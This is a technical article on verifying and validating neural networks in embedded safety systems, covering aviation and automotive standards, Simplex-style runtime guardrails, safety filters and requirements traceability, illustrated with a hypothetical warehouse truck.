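# Verification and validation of neural networks and their deterministic safety guardrails in embedded systems

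## Why a neural network inside an embedded system needs two kinds of evidence

An embedded system is a computer built into a machine to do a fixed job, such as controlling a brake, an engine or a pump. It usually runs on a small processor with little memory, and it has to deliver each result within a set time. For decades engineers wrote all the software for these systems by hand, and the safety standards for aircraft, cars and industrial plant developed around that practice. Some embedded systems now also contain a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by fitting the function to example data. Engineers use a network when they cannot write down a rule for the job, and the network is hard to check because there is no such rule to compare it with.

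In one common design, the network proposes an output and a guardrail, which is conventional deterministic code, checks, limits or replaces it. In a hypothetical driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse, a camera and a laser scanner observe the aisle ahead. Preprocessing code turns their readings into an array of numbers of fixed size and scale. The inference code, the software that runs the trained network on the truck's processor, uses that array to compute a proposed speed, say 1.8 metres per second. If the measured distance to the nearest obstacle allows only 1.0 metre per second, the guardrail sends 1.0 to the motor controller. If the proposal is missing or absurd, the guardrail switches to a fallback, a simpler controller or safe action, which on this truck means braking to a standstill. The truck may also have a monitor, a runtime check that estimates how far to trust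 the network's current input or output.

The neural-network component consists of the trained network, with its weights frozen at release, and the processing of its inputs and outputs. (Aviation documents use the term "machine learning constituent" for nearly the same thing.) Conventional methods can check the guardrail and the inference code, because engineers wrote both to a specification. These methods can't establish whether 1.8 metres per second was a sensible proposal. That requires a second kind of evidence, about how well the network performs, under which conditions, and for how long after release.

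### Verification, validation and criticality levels

Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements and the finished product are right for the intended use. Suppose a requirement limits the truck to 1.0 metre per second whenever the scanner measures an obstacle within three metres. An engineer can verify that the truck meets this requirement by placing a box at 2.9 metres and recording the speed. To validate the requirement, the engineer might watch staff step out from behind the racks and may conclude that three metres is too short on a wet floor. The requirement would then be wrong even though the code met it. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in a different sense. Their "validation dataset" is a set of examples that they hold back from training to compare candidate models.

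The amount of evidence a standard requires for an item depends on the item's criticality level, which reflects how much harm its failure could cause. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL), from A, where a failure could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), whose letters run in the opposite order, with D the strictest. Industrial standards use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A stricter level requires more reviews, more thorough testing, and more independence between developers and reviewers.

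### What conventional verification assumes

Current aviation standards assume that engineers specify a system's behaviour explicitly, can trace it and can verify it with deterministic tests (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). A trained neural network undermines each part of that assumption in a different way.

A reviewer can check the truck's guardrail against its written requirement by taking any distance, applying the rule and working out the speed the code should produce. The network has no such rule. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA. A helicopter has no on-board sensor for its weight, so the researchers trained a network to estimate it at take-off from 14 flight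 parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, sampled twice a second over 25 time steps. No known formula connects those 350 numbers to the weight, so the researchers could not state the expected output for a given input and instead wrote requirements about average error. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes more generally that the usual flow of requirements from system to part may not fully describe how data-driven systems behave.

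Traceability is also harder for a neural network. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to a line of code and name the requirement it serves. A network's code performs much the same multiplications and additions whatever the network does. The weights determine its behaviour, and nobody can name the purpose of a single weight. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE's joint committee on AI for a meeting with the US regulator, describes this as a low-level design that a machine develops and that does not trace directly to functional needs. The inference code does trace to requirements such as "compute this layer", and those links are sound, but a reviewer can't use them to determine whether the truck will slow down for a person.

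The last assumption is that measuring test coverage will reveal unintended code. Engineers run tests derived from the requirements and record which parts of the program execute. A part that never executes points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code without a purpose. Almost every input exercises the whole of a neural network, so one test case can reach 100 per cent coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues observe, and the measure no longer reveals these problems. The network can still behave in unintended ways. If nearly all the people in the truck's training images wore high-visibility vests, the network may have learned to slow down for vests rather than people. Its inference code would be correct and fully exercised, but the network would propose full speed towards a visitor in a grey coat.

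### Repeatable outputs, unspecified behaviour

A frozen neural network gives the same output for the same input, weights and arithmetic, and Bezzecchi and colleagues are explicit that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. It is therefore mostly wrong to blame randomness for the difficulty of verifying such a network, though people often do. Even the aviation committee's scope statement, on the EUROCAE page *WG-114*, describes AI as a technology that "has fundamentally non-deterministic qualities".

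There are exceptions, but engineers can usually design systems to avoid them. Parallel hardware may vary the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the rounding. Some networks carry an internal state from one input to the next. Valot and colleagues use such a network and reset its state to zero before each estimate, so the result depends only on the current sample. A network that keeps learning in service would change its behaviour, but the aviation documents described below do not yet allow such networks in safety-related use.

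What remains is that nobody specified the behaviour input by input. The helicopter team's substitute shows what a requirement can look like under those conditions. Its main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimates ŷ and the true weights y over n test samples:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

On test data not used in training, this error must stay below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and R², the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates account for, must exceed 80 per cent. Because any test set is finite, the team also requires each measure, taken over the whole operating domain (the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work), to lie within 5 per cent of its test value with a probability of at least 99 per cent. Over the whole domain, the limits therefore loosen to 3.15 per cent for the error and 76 per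 cent for R².

Engineers can verify such requirements, but they guarantee less than the guardrail's requirements do. For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 5,000 kilograms, 3 per cent is 150 kilograms. A network whose estimates are wrong by 100 kilograms on 95 per cent of inputs and by 1,000 kilograms on the other 5 per cent has an average error of 145 kilograms, which is within that limit. This average is taken over different inputs, so it does not give the chance of failure on each attempt, as a relay's failure rate does. Given the same readings, the network repeats its 1,000-kilogram error exactly, so a second identical copy on board would not protect against it.

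A few networks do have a complete specification, though a network that sets speeds from camera images in a warehouse does not. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that compress the tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original tables need far more memory than current avionics computers have, but they list the correct advisory for every combination of inputs on a grid. The researchers could therefore run the network on every grid point and, wherever it was wrong, store the correct advisory in a small table that overrides the network in operation. In the configurations they recommend, the network reproduces at least 97 per cent of the data and the small table corrects the rest. The guarantee covers the grid points and depends on the original tables being fit for purpose, which is a question for validation.

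### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers usually draw the development of a safety-related system as a V. The left arm goes from system requirements through design to code, and the right arm consists of tests, each of which checks the matching stage on the left. The V has no stage for collecting data or training a model. EASA's guidance and the draft aviation standard ED-324 therefore add a learning cycle before the implementation cycle, and the two Vs together form a W.

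In the first V, engineers write the requirements for the neural-network component and define its operating domain. They collect and prepare data and divide it into training, validation and test sets. They then design and train the model, and check the data and the trained model against the requirements. EASA calls the discipline that governs this work learning assurance. It consists of planned and systematic actions to show that errors in the learning process have been identified and that the component performs and generalises as required. The first V ends with a description of the trained model's architecture and weights.

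The second V turns that description into a product. Its central condition, set out in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), is that the implementation must keep the meaning of the trained model. From this point, the work falls under the existing standards, unchanged, with DO-178C covering airborne software and DO-254 covering airborne hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers cannot confirm that the implemented model still matches the trained one by checking individual software or hardware items, so they have to assess this after integration.

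The two Vs connect less neatly in practice than in the diagram. DO-178C starts from high-level software requirements, and Valot and colleagues found it unclear how these should relate to the requirements of the first V. They treated the two sets as identical, including the statistical error limits. They also managed the weights as a data item separate from the program, so that they can retrain the network without changing the code's documents. They describe the rest of the implementation as fairly classical.

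On the warehouse truck, the guardrail would follow an ordinary V throughout. The inference code would be covered in the second half of the W, and whether the network proposes sensible speeds would be assessed mainly in the first half. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has criticized this scheme because it worries that ED-324 focuses on the development process and puts too little emphasis on evaluating the model used in flight.

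### The standards and where they stand

The conventional standards are old and stable. DO-178C dates from 2011. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, reached its second edition in 2010, and ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles, reached its second edition in 2018. All three concentrate on faults such as programming mistakes, broken sensors and failed memory cells, but a neural network can cause harm even when the system has no such fault.

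For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) partly fills the gap. It covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian against low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both automotive standards to AI and adds guidance on data, training and monitoring. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO has to renew, revise or withdraw after three years, at the end of 2027. A revision is planned. The industrial counterpart, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is a technical report and contains no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would contain them.

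Aviation has the most detailed plan, but its main document, ED-324/ARP6983, has not been published. EUROCAE, the European body for avionics standards, is writing it jointly with its American counterpart, SAE. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), regulators are expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, so a company that follows it would have met the rules. The publication date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once aimed for the end of 2025. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. By late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and had scheduled the companion volumes of use cases and supporting information for mid-2027.

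The delay matters because EASA is writing binding rules in parallel. Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act and contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA also issues a Concept Paper, which is guidance without legal force. It released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August.

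### The limits on criticality level

Both aviation efforts began by excluding DAL A and B, the two most critical levels. The first issue of ED-324 covers only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and only at DAL C and D. In the 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE rule out using the document where the safety assessment calls for a higher item level, to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA separately said that it would at first accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no level A or B items.

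Neither cap appears to have moved. The committee plans a second issue of ED-324, but the addition it has announced is more learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, not higher levels. The evidence for EASA is weaker. In Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway*, the agency still describes NPA 2025-07 as "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems", but its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 does not mention criticality levels. The announcement extends the guidance to "Level 3" AI (EASA, 2026), but this does not relax the cap, because EASA's AI levels, which run from 0 to 3, describe how much authority passes from the human to the machine and are separate from the DAL, which measures harm.

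The caps roughly match what engineers have shown so far. Christensen and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that machine learning was compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C in selected applications, including a runway sign classifier, but that standard methods fall short above that level. The helicopter weight estimator also assumes DAL C.

EASA expects a neural network to meet the full rigour of its assigned level, however small a part of the system it is. A designer who wants to use one in a more dangerous function therefore has to rely on the system's architecture, and convince the authority that independent conventional code, built to the higher level, will prevent the harm when the network is wrong.

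## How a deterministic guardrail limits the network

The harm a guardrail can prevent depends on the information it has. The simplest guardrails examine only the network's output. More capable ones also measure the machine's state, predict its state at the next check and keep a second controller ready to take over. Each addition helps the guardrail catch more of the network's errors but also adds code and assumptions that engineers have to verify.

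### Limits on range and rate

A range limit replaces any output outside fixed bounds with the nearest permitted value. If the warehouse truck has a top speed of 5 metres per second, the guardrail reduces a proposed speed of 9 metres per second to 5. A rate limit restricts how fast the output may change, so one extreme proposal cannot jolt the pallets off the truck.

Both limits take a few lines of code and need no extra sensor, but a badly chosen rate limit can cause an accident. If the limiter lets the commanded speed change by only 1 metre per second each second, in either direction, a truck travelling at 4 metres per second needs 8 metres to stop, even if the network immediately outputs a speed of zero. The limiter should therefore restrict acceleration much more tightly than deceleration.

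Neither limit checks whether a speed suits the situation. A proposed speed of 4 metres per second is within range and may be only slightly above the previous speed of 3.9, but it is still wrong if a person is standing two metres ahead.

### A speed check with its own distance sensor

To catch that error, the guardrail has to measure the distance. On the truck, a range sensor separate from the sensors that feed the network measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle ahead. The network proposes a speed v, and the guardrail accepts it only if

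v·t + v²/(2a) + m ≤ d

The first term is the distance the truck covers in the reaction time t, which runs from the measurement until the brakes take hold. The second is the distance it needs to brake from v to a standstill at a deceleration a, and m is a safety margin. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

v_max = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a(d − m))

With t = 0.4 s, a = 3 m/s², m = 0.5 m and d = 6 m, the speed limit is about 4.67 m/s, so the guardrail accepts a proposal of 4.5 m/s and rejects one of 5 m/s. If the obstacle is only 1.07 m away, the limit falls to 1.0 m/s.

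Engineers can verify this code completely, but its protection depends on the accuracy of the numbers in it. On a wet floor that limits deceleration to 2 m/s², a truck travelling at 4.67 m/s needs 7.3 metres to stop and hits an obstacle 6 metres away. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. A person walking towards the truck at 1.5 m/s covers a further 1.5·(t + v/a) metres before it stops. With that term included, the speed limit at 6 metres drops to about 3.36 m/s. Engineers determine during validation whether the truck needs the extra term.

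A checker with a veto can only accept or reject a proposal. The arrangement is attractive because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A short program can confirm that a list is sorted correctly, however it was sorted, and a slow but proven routine can sort the list again if the check fails. Recovery is harder in a moving truck, because when the guardrail rejects a proposal, the replacement has to start from the speed and position that earlier proposals produced.

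### The Simplex architecture and its switching rule

The Simplex architecture deals with this problem by keeping a second controller ready and switching to it early enough. Engineers first used it in the 1990s to try out new controllers on running systems, and Lui Sha gave the best-known account in 2001. In a dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

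In a Simplex system, a high-performance controller, here the network, normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller serves as the fallback. Switching logic selects the controller in charge at regular intervals.

The logic must switch while the fallback can still cope. It is not enough for the current state to be safe: a truck travelling at 4.67 metres per second two metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no braking can prevent the collision. The rule is that the fallback must be able to keep the system safe from every state the system could reach before the next check. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The logic may accept a network output u in state x only if

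Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, u, T) contains every state the system could reach from x under that output during the interval T between checks.

The truck's formula meets this rule only if t includes the wait until the next check. If that wait accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 seconds, a designer who leaves it out will set t to 0.3 seconds and permit 4.91 metres per second at a distance of 6 metres. The truck will then use almost all of its half-metre margin, even on a dry floor.

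Aviation has a standard for this pattern, F3269, which the standards body ASTM first issued in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the method run-time assurance. It surrounds the unproven "complex function" with four parts that developers must build to the required level: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. The monitor must trigger the switch early enough for the recovery to keep the aircraft within its safety bounds, because any violation of those bounds counts as a failure of the whole system.

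Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), several of whom helped to write that edition, explain its reasoning in *ASTM F3269*. For every operating point of the complex function, the designer must show that a monitor can detect misbehaviour and that a recovery function can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation there. The truck's designers would have to check the warehouse in the same way and might exclude a ramp on which the brakes cannot deliver 3 m/s².

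A truck can reach a safe state by stopping, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its recovery function is much harder to design. Even so, *GURU* (2026) cites uses of the pattern in flight control and autonomous spacecraft.

### Filters that change the output as little as possible

A Simplex system discards the network's output entirely when it switches. If the network proposes 5 metres per second and the limit is 4.67, the truck brakes, although a small correction would have been enough. A safety filter makes that correction. It replaces the network's output u_net with the nearest output that satisfies the safety condition:

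u* = the u that minimises ‖u − u_net‖², subject to u being safe in state x

When the network proposes only a speed v, the filter outputs the smaller of v and v_max. If the network also proposes a steering angle, the filter must find the nearest safe combination of speed and angle, which usually means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

Many filters define "safe" through a barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive in every permitted state. The filter allows only outputs for which h falls no faster than a chosen multiple of its current value, α·h. This condition hardly restricts the network far from the boundary, but prevents h from falling at the boundary, where h = 0. For the truck, h can be the unused distance, d − m − v·t − v²/(2a). At the boundary, a truck moving at 4.67 m/s must decelerate at about 2.4 m/s² or more. The brakes can deliver 3 m/s², so a permitted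 command always exists in this simplified model. Designers have to prove that this is also true of their own machine, because otherwise the filter may have no safe output to send.

Filters and fallbacks therefore often appear together. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime layer with a monitor, a verified safe controller and either shielding, which blocks or corrects unsafe actions, or switching. The truck can use the same combination, capping excessive speeds at v_max and braking to a standstill when the network's output is missing or the range sensor fails.

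### Isolation

A guardrail cannot reliably limit the network if a fault in the network's software can overwrite the guardrail's memory or keep its code from running. This is a real risk because networks usually run on large, general-purpose software. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) points out that the common frameworks were not written to safety standards. They rely on many third-party libraries and typically run under Linux, and the hardware that accelerates them is designed for a short average response time rather than a guaranteed maximum.

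Separate memory prevents the network's software from changing the guardrail's data. Reserved processor time ensures that the guardrail runs on schedule even when inference takes too long. Separate power keeps the guardrail working when the network's computer loses its supply. If all power fails, a brake that needs power to stay open will stop the truck. The network must have no direct connection to the motor, because it would bypass the guardrail.

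A watchdog timer detects late outputs. It restarts whenever a new output arrives and triggers the fallback if it runs out. It must check that the output is new, not just that a value is present. If the inference code hangs, the last proposal may stay in shared memory, and 4 metres per second will look normal even though the network computed it for the previous aisle. A counter that increases with every output lets the watchdog detect this.

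Designers can isolate the network from the guardrail by running them on two separate computers, which adds size and weight and uses more power. Alternatively, they can run both on one computer with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and assigns each its own memory and processor cores. The network and the guardrail still share a chip and its power supply, so a failure in the chip or the supply can disable both.

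### Two Simplex experiments on real machines

Nesti and colleagues used a hypervisor to build two working examples, each on a single chip. In both, a "rich" domain ran the neural network and a "safe" domain held the monitor, the fallback and the connection to the motors.

The researchers' first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by swinging a horizontal arm. The rich domain had three processor cores and ran Linux, while the safe domain had one core and ran a small real-time operating system. The researchers trained the network's 769 parameters in simulation. Its four inputs were the angles and speeds of the arm and the rod. The control loop ran every 4 milliseconds and the safety monitor every 2.

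The researchers used an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, to approximate the region from which the fallback could bring the rod back upright, where x is the state and P is a matrix computed in advance. The monitor calculated xᵀPx in less than half a microsecond and switched to the fallback when the value reached 1. It returned control to the network only after the value had fallen below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the system flip rapidly between the controllers. In the run they show, the researchers pushed the rod and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod before the network resumed control.

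This monitor did not fully implement the switching rule. It tested only the current state, but Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. They left out the prediction because time and computing resources were limited and the ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and they saw no failures caused by the omission. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent and found no state from which the fallback failed, which is good evidence for a laboratory pendulum but not a proof.

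Over 10,000 samples, the round trip from the safe domain through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest trip finished only 24 microseconds before the deadline, and a longer test might have included a slower one. The architecture tolerates late outputs because the monitor checks whether the network's output is fresh and can switch to the fallback if it is not.

The second machine was a small four-wheeled rover driving a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. A laser scanner supplied distances ahead and at 45 degrees to each side ten times a second. The network used these distances to set the rover's speed and rate of turn, while a camera scanned for a code that marked the end of the course. The guardrail used only the laser. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in an outer zone around obstacles and at 1 metre per second in a middle zone. In the inner zone,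 it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

The researchers set the zones by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. They drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guardrail triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 metre per second to 2. The guardrail limited the commands near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop.

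The side zones were a weak point. The researchers made them smaller than the worst case required, because larger zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this by noting that the network's last layer cannot produce a speed above 1 metre per second. The safety of the side zones therefore depended partly on the network they were meant to guard, and the simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover withstood the attack, but this was a demonstration, and the rover was not moving at full speed. Its safe domain also ran a stripped-down Linux, which would be difficult to certify at a high criticality level.

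### Why perception is harder to guard than control

The pendulum's monitor could check the network's commands because accurate sensors measured the state directly. When the network itself estimates the state, the guardrail has no such reference. If the network misses a person and classifies the aisle as clear, a range limit, rate limit or braking formula cannot detect the error. The guardrail needs its own information about the scene, from another sensor or at least from a different method.

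The truck's range sensor gives the guardrail only distances. If the truck has to drive through a curtain of plastic strips between two halls, the guardrail treats the curtain as an obstacle and stops the truck. If the designers let the network cancel the stop whenever it recognises a curtain, the guardrail no longer protects a person whom the network mistakes for one.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex idea to this problem in self-driving cars. The car's learned software detects objects and plans the route. A separate safety layer uses a conventional geometric algorithm to group laser-scanner points into obstacles, and brakes if the learned software has missed one that matters.

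The researchers had analysed the geometric algorithm and derived conditions under which it is certain to detect an obstacle. An obstacle at distance x must be at least k·x + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. This condition implies a maximum speed. If the warehouse truck had invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, its scanner would be certain to detect an object 20 centimetres high only within 5 metres, and the braking formula would limit the truck to about 4.13 metres per second even in an aisle that appears empty.

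This guarantee covers detecting obstacles but not classifying them. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary and sensors work, though it still holds for vehicles moving away. The safety layer's only response is a full stop, and without lane information it may brake for a parked car that is not in the way.

### Letting the checker use the network's output

Lane information would prevent many of those stops, but in self-driving software it usually comes from a neural network. Safety-critical designs traditionally keep neural network outputs out of the checker, because an error in them could disable the protection. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) set out conditions under which they consider it acceptable for the checker to use these outputs.

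The method models the software as a graph whose arrows show which function depends on which. The checker guards one function, here obstacle detection. It may use the output of another learned function only if that function and the guarded one are independent, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from either one to the other. Lane detection meets this condition in the system studied, but an image-processing stage that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because an error there could corrupt both the detector and its checker. The checker also may not use functions that depend on the detector's results, such as the route planner, because this would create a loop. The analysis requires a graph with no loops and a single final output.

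Under these conditions, the car stays protected from a failure of obstacle detection as long as lane detection is correct. If both fail, the risk is higher than in Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action and f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle. Let f₃ be the probability that the lane error also misleads the checker. When both faults are present, the probability of an unsafe action is

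- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no checker.

If each of the three probabilities is 0.5, the results are 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75.

Bansal and colleagues argue that relying on lane detection does not weaken the checker's guarantee, because a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, just as it would be with faulty brakes. The comparison is limited, though, because a misplaced lane boundary can now make the checker dismiss an obstacle directly ahead, for which Perception Simplex would have braked. Two functions that do not depend on each other can also fail from a shared cause, such as glare, and in the system Bansal and colleagues tested, one large network produces both outputs.

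In a driving simulator, the researchers made the learned software miss a parked obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, and they ran each configuration ten times. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed the route only once, because it kept braking for an obstacle that was not in the way. The version with lane information usually released the throttle instead and completed seven runs. It took about 15 seconds. The unguarded car took 10.5 seconds but exceeded the speed at which the guarantee holds. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car crashed in all ten runs, and both guarded versions stopped every time.

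These runs measured the benefit of the lane information but not its risk, because the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct. The scenes also had clear weather and no traffic.

In Synergistic Simplex, the checker reports the violated constraint back to the learned planner, which can propose one new action before the fallback takes over. The checker examines the new proposal as strictly as the first, so this feedback doesn't require trusting the network. In a separate test of the feedback, in another simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone.

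### Whether a cautious guardrail makes the machine useless

Only one route in ten was completed, which supports the common objection that a guardrail makes a machine safe but useless if it stops the machine for everything. The warehouse truck could have the same problem. If the end of a rack is 1.5 metres ahead as the truck enters a turn, the formula limits the truck to about 1.5 metres per second, even though its path will miss the rack. Needless stops can also reduce safety by pressuring engineers to loosen the limits, and the rover's undersized side zones are a small example of this.

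Designers can make the guardrail less restrictive by capping the speed before ordering a stop, as the rover did, or by having the planner generate another plan. They can also give the checker better information, although every new source adds an assumption. Shortening the reaction time helps too, and it requires no extra trust in the network. If the truck's engineers halve the reaction time to 0.2 seconds, the speed limit at 6 metres rises from 4.67 to 5.18 metres per second, which is above the truck's top speed.

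Even if a guardrail rarely interferes, the machine may still fail at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars faulty instructions that were safe from moment to moment but ruined the journey, for example by skipping a required checkpoint. A conventional Simplex guardrail detected none of these faults. The cars completed their missions in about 44 per cent of 108 runs, the same share as with no guardrail. With a check that predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the share rose to 73 per cent. Similarly, a collision guardrail won't correct a truck that avoids every obstacle but delivers pallets to the wrong bay.

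The objection is therefore strong against guardrails that can only stop the machine, but much weaker against those that can respond in degrees. The system's usefulness needs its own requirements and tests, and most of the evidence for it has to come from the network.

### Whether a guardrail can lower the network's criticality level

A guardrail takes less work to verify than a network, so developers would like assurance credit for it. With that credit, the authority would require less evidence about the network because the guardrail prevents the harm. The credit matters a great deal in aviation, where the planned rules exclude networks at the two most critical levels.

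ASTM F3269 presents run-time assurance as an alternative to the evidence that developers normally build up during design. The complex function may be a commercial product without available source code, and developers may update it after certification with little extra work. The guardrail needs the rigorous assurance instead. Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a function whose role demands assurance level A, where the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. They also note earlier work that gives the complex function partial credit for whatever assurance it already has.

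Regulators have been less lenient, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers. EASA demands full rigour even when the network is a small part of a larger system. The FAA similarly gave no relief to a Collins Aerospace network for being one component of the software, even though its function, recommending cruising altitudes to pilots, was only at level D and a pilot always made the decision.

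These positions conflict less than they seem to. Being part of a larger system is different from having an independent guardrail that blocks dangerous outputs, and the Collins network was already at the lowest level that has any effect on safety. ARP4754A, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, allows a lower level for one of two independent parts if the harm can occur only when both fail. ISO 26262 has a comparable rule for cars. It is still unsettled whether authorities will apply this reasoning to a neural network. F3269 doesn't resolve this, because it is an industry standard that each authority can accept or reject.

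Even a favourable decision would cover only the hazards that the guardrail checks. The truck's speed limit could receive credit for preventing collisions ahead, but not for preventing a bad steering command from tipping the load. The accident rate would also still depend on the network's error rate. Suppose the guardrail fails to stop one dangerous proposal in 100,000, independently of the network's errors. If the network makes ten such proposals an hour, the truck has an accident about once in 10,000 hours. If it makes one every hundred hours, the truck has an accident about once in 10 million hours.

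## Tracing requirements to the guardrail, the data and the model

Developers can claim assurance credit for a guardrail only if they can show that it covers every hazard assigned to it and does nothing else. They show this through traceability, which means recording links in both directions between each hazard or requirement and the design, code and tests that address it. These links reach individual lines of the guardrail's code, but for the network they pass through the training data and end at the trained model as a whole.

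### From a hazard to a line of code and back

The warehouse truck's most serious hazard is striking a person. Suppose its developers label this hazard H1 and derive safety requirement S1 from it: the truck shall never travel too fast to stop before striking a person. The guardrail cannot meet S1 alone, because its range sensor measures only what is already ahead of the truck. The sensor cannot detect someone beside a rack who is about to step out, but the network's camera may show that person. The developers therefore split S1 into two requirements. The guardrail must keep the truck slow enough to stop for anything the sensor measures, and the network must propose a low speed when a person is near the path.

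The guardrail's share leads to a short chain, which uses the braking formula from the previous section:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard H1 | The truck strikes a person. |
| Safety requirement S1 | The truck shall never travel too fast to stop before striking a person. |
| Guardrail requirement G4 | In every cycle, the guardrail shall limit the commanded speed to v_max for the measured distance, with t = 0.4 s, a = 3 m/s² and m = 0.5 m. |
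| Code | `if (v_cmd > v_max) v_cmd = v_max;` |
| Test T17 | At a distance of 6 m, a proposal of 5 m/s shall give a command of 4.67 m/s, and a proposal of 4.5 m/s shall pass unchanged. |

The numbers in G4 need their own links. The deceleration of 3 m/s², for example, comes from a brake test on a dry floor. If the operator later fits harder tyres that reduce it to 2.5 m/s², the engineers can follow the links from the brake test to G4, and from there to the code and T17. The expected value in T17 must then change to 4.34 m/s.

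A reviewer also follows the links in reverse, taking each line of code and looking for the requirement it serves. Suppose the reviewer finds this one:

`if (service_mode) v_max = 5.0;`

A technician added the service-mode line during installation to drive the truck past a blocked sensor, and nobody removed it. No requirement mentions a service mode. T17 still passes because it never sets the flag, but a fault or a careless operator could set the flag and switch off the speed limit near people. The developers must either delete the line or keep it and write a requirement for it, assess its hazards and test it. Under DO-178C, a requirement that comes from a design decision rather than a higher-level requirement is a derived requirement. Safety engineers have to review it because no hazard analysis has considered it yet.

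Complete trace links don't prove that the linked content is right. G4, the code and T17 are consistent with each other, but all three rely on a braking formula that assumes the obstacle is stationary.

### The network's chain runs through its data

The network's share of S1 also needs a requirement that engineers can test. Suppose N1 states that when a person is no more than 8 metres ahead and within 1 metre of the truck's path, the network shall propose at most 1.5 m/s in at least 99 per cent of camera frames. From N1, the links lead to:

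- the operating domain, which lists aisle widths, light levels and the postures and clothing of people;
- data requirements, such as 2,000 images for each combination of light level and posture, with high-visibility vests in no more than half of them;
- dataset version 7, with the source and labels of each image;
- training run 31, with its program, settings and random seed;
- model version 12, with its architecture and a checksum of its weights; and
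- a test result of 99.3 per cent on images that the developers did not use in training.

This chain helps engineers investigate failures. If the truck fails to slow down for a crouching person, an engineer can look up the model version, find its training run and dataset, and count the crouching people in the images. If there are only 40, the engineer checks the data requirement. Either it specified 2,000 and too few were collected, or nobody had listed crouching in the operating domain.

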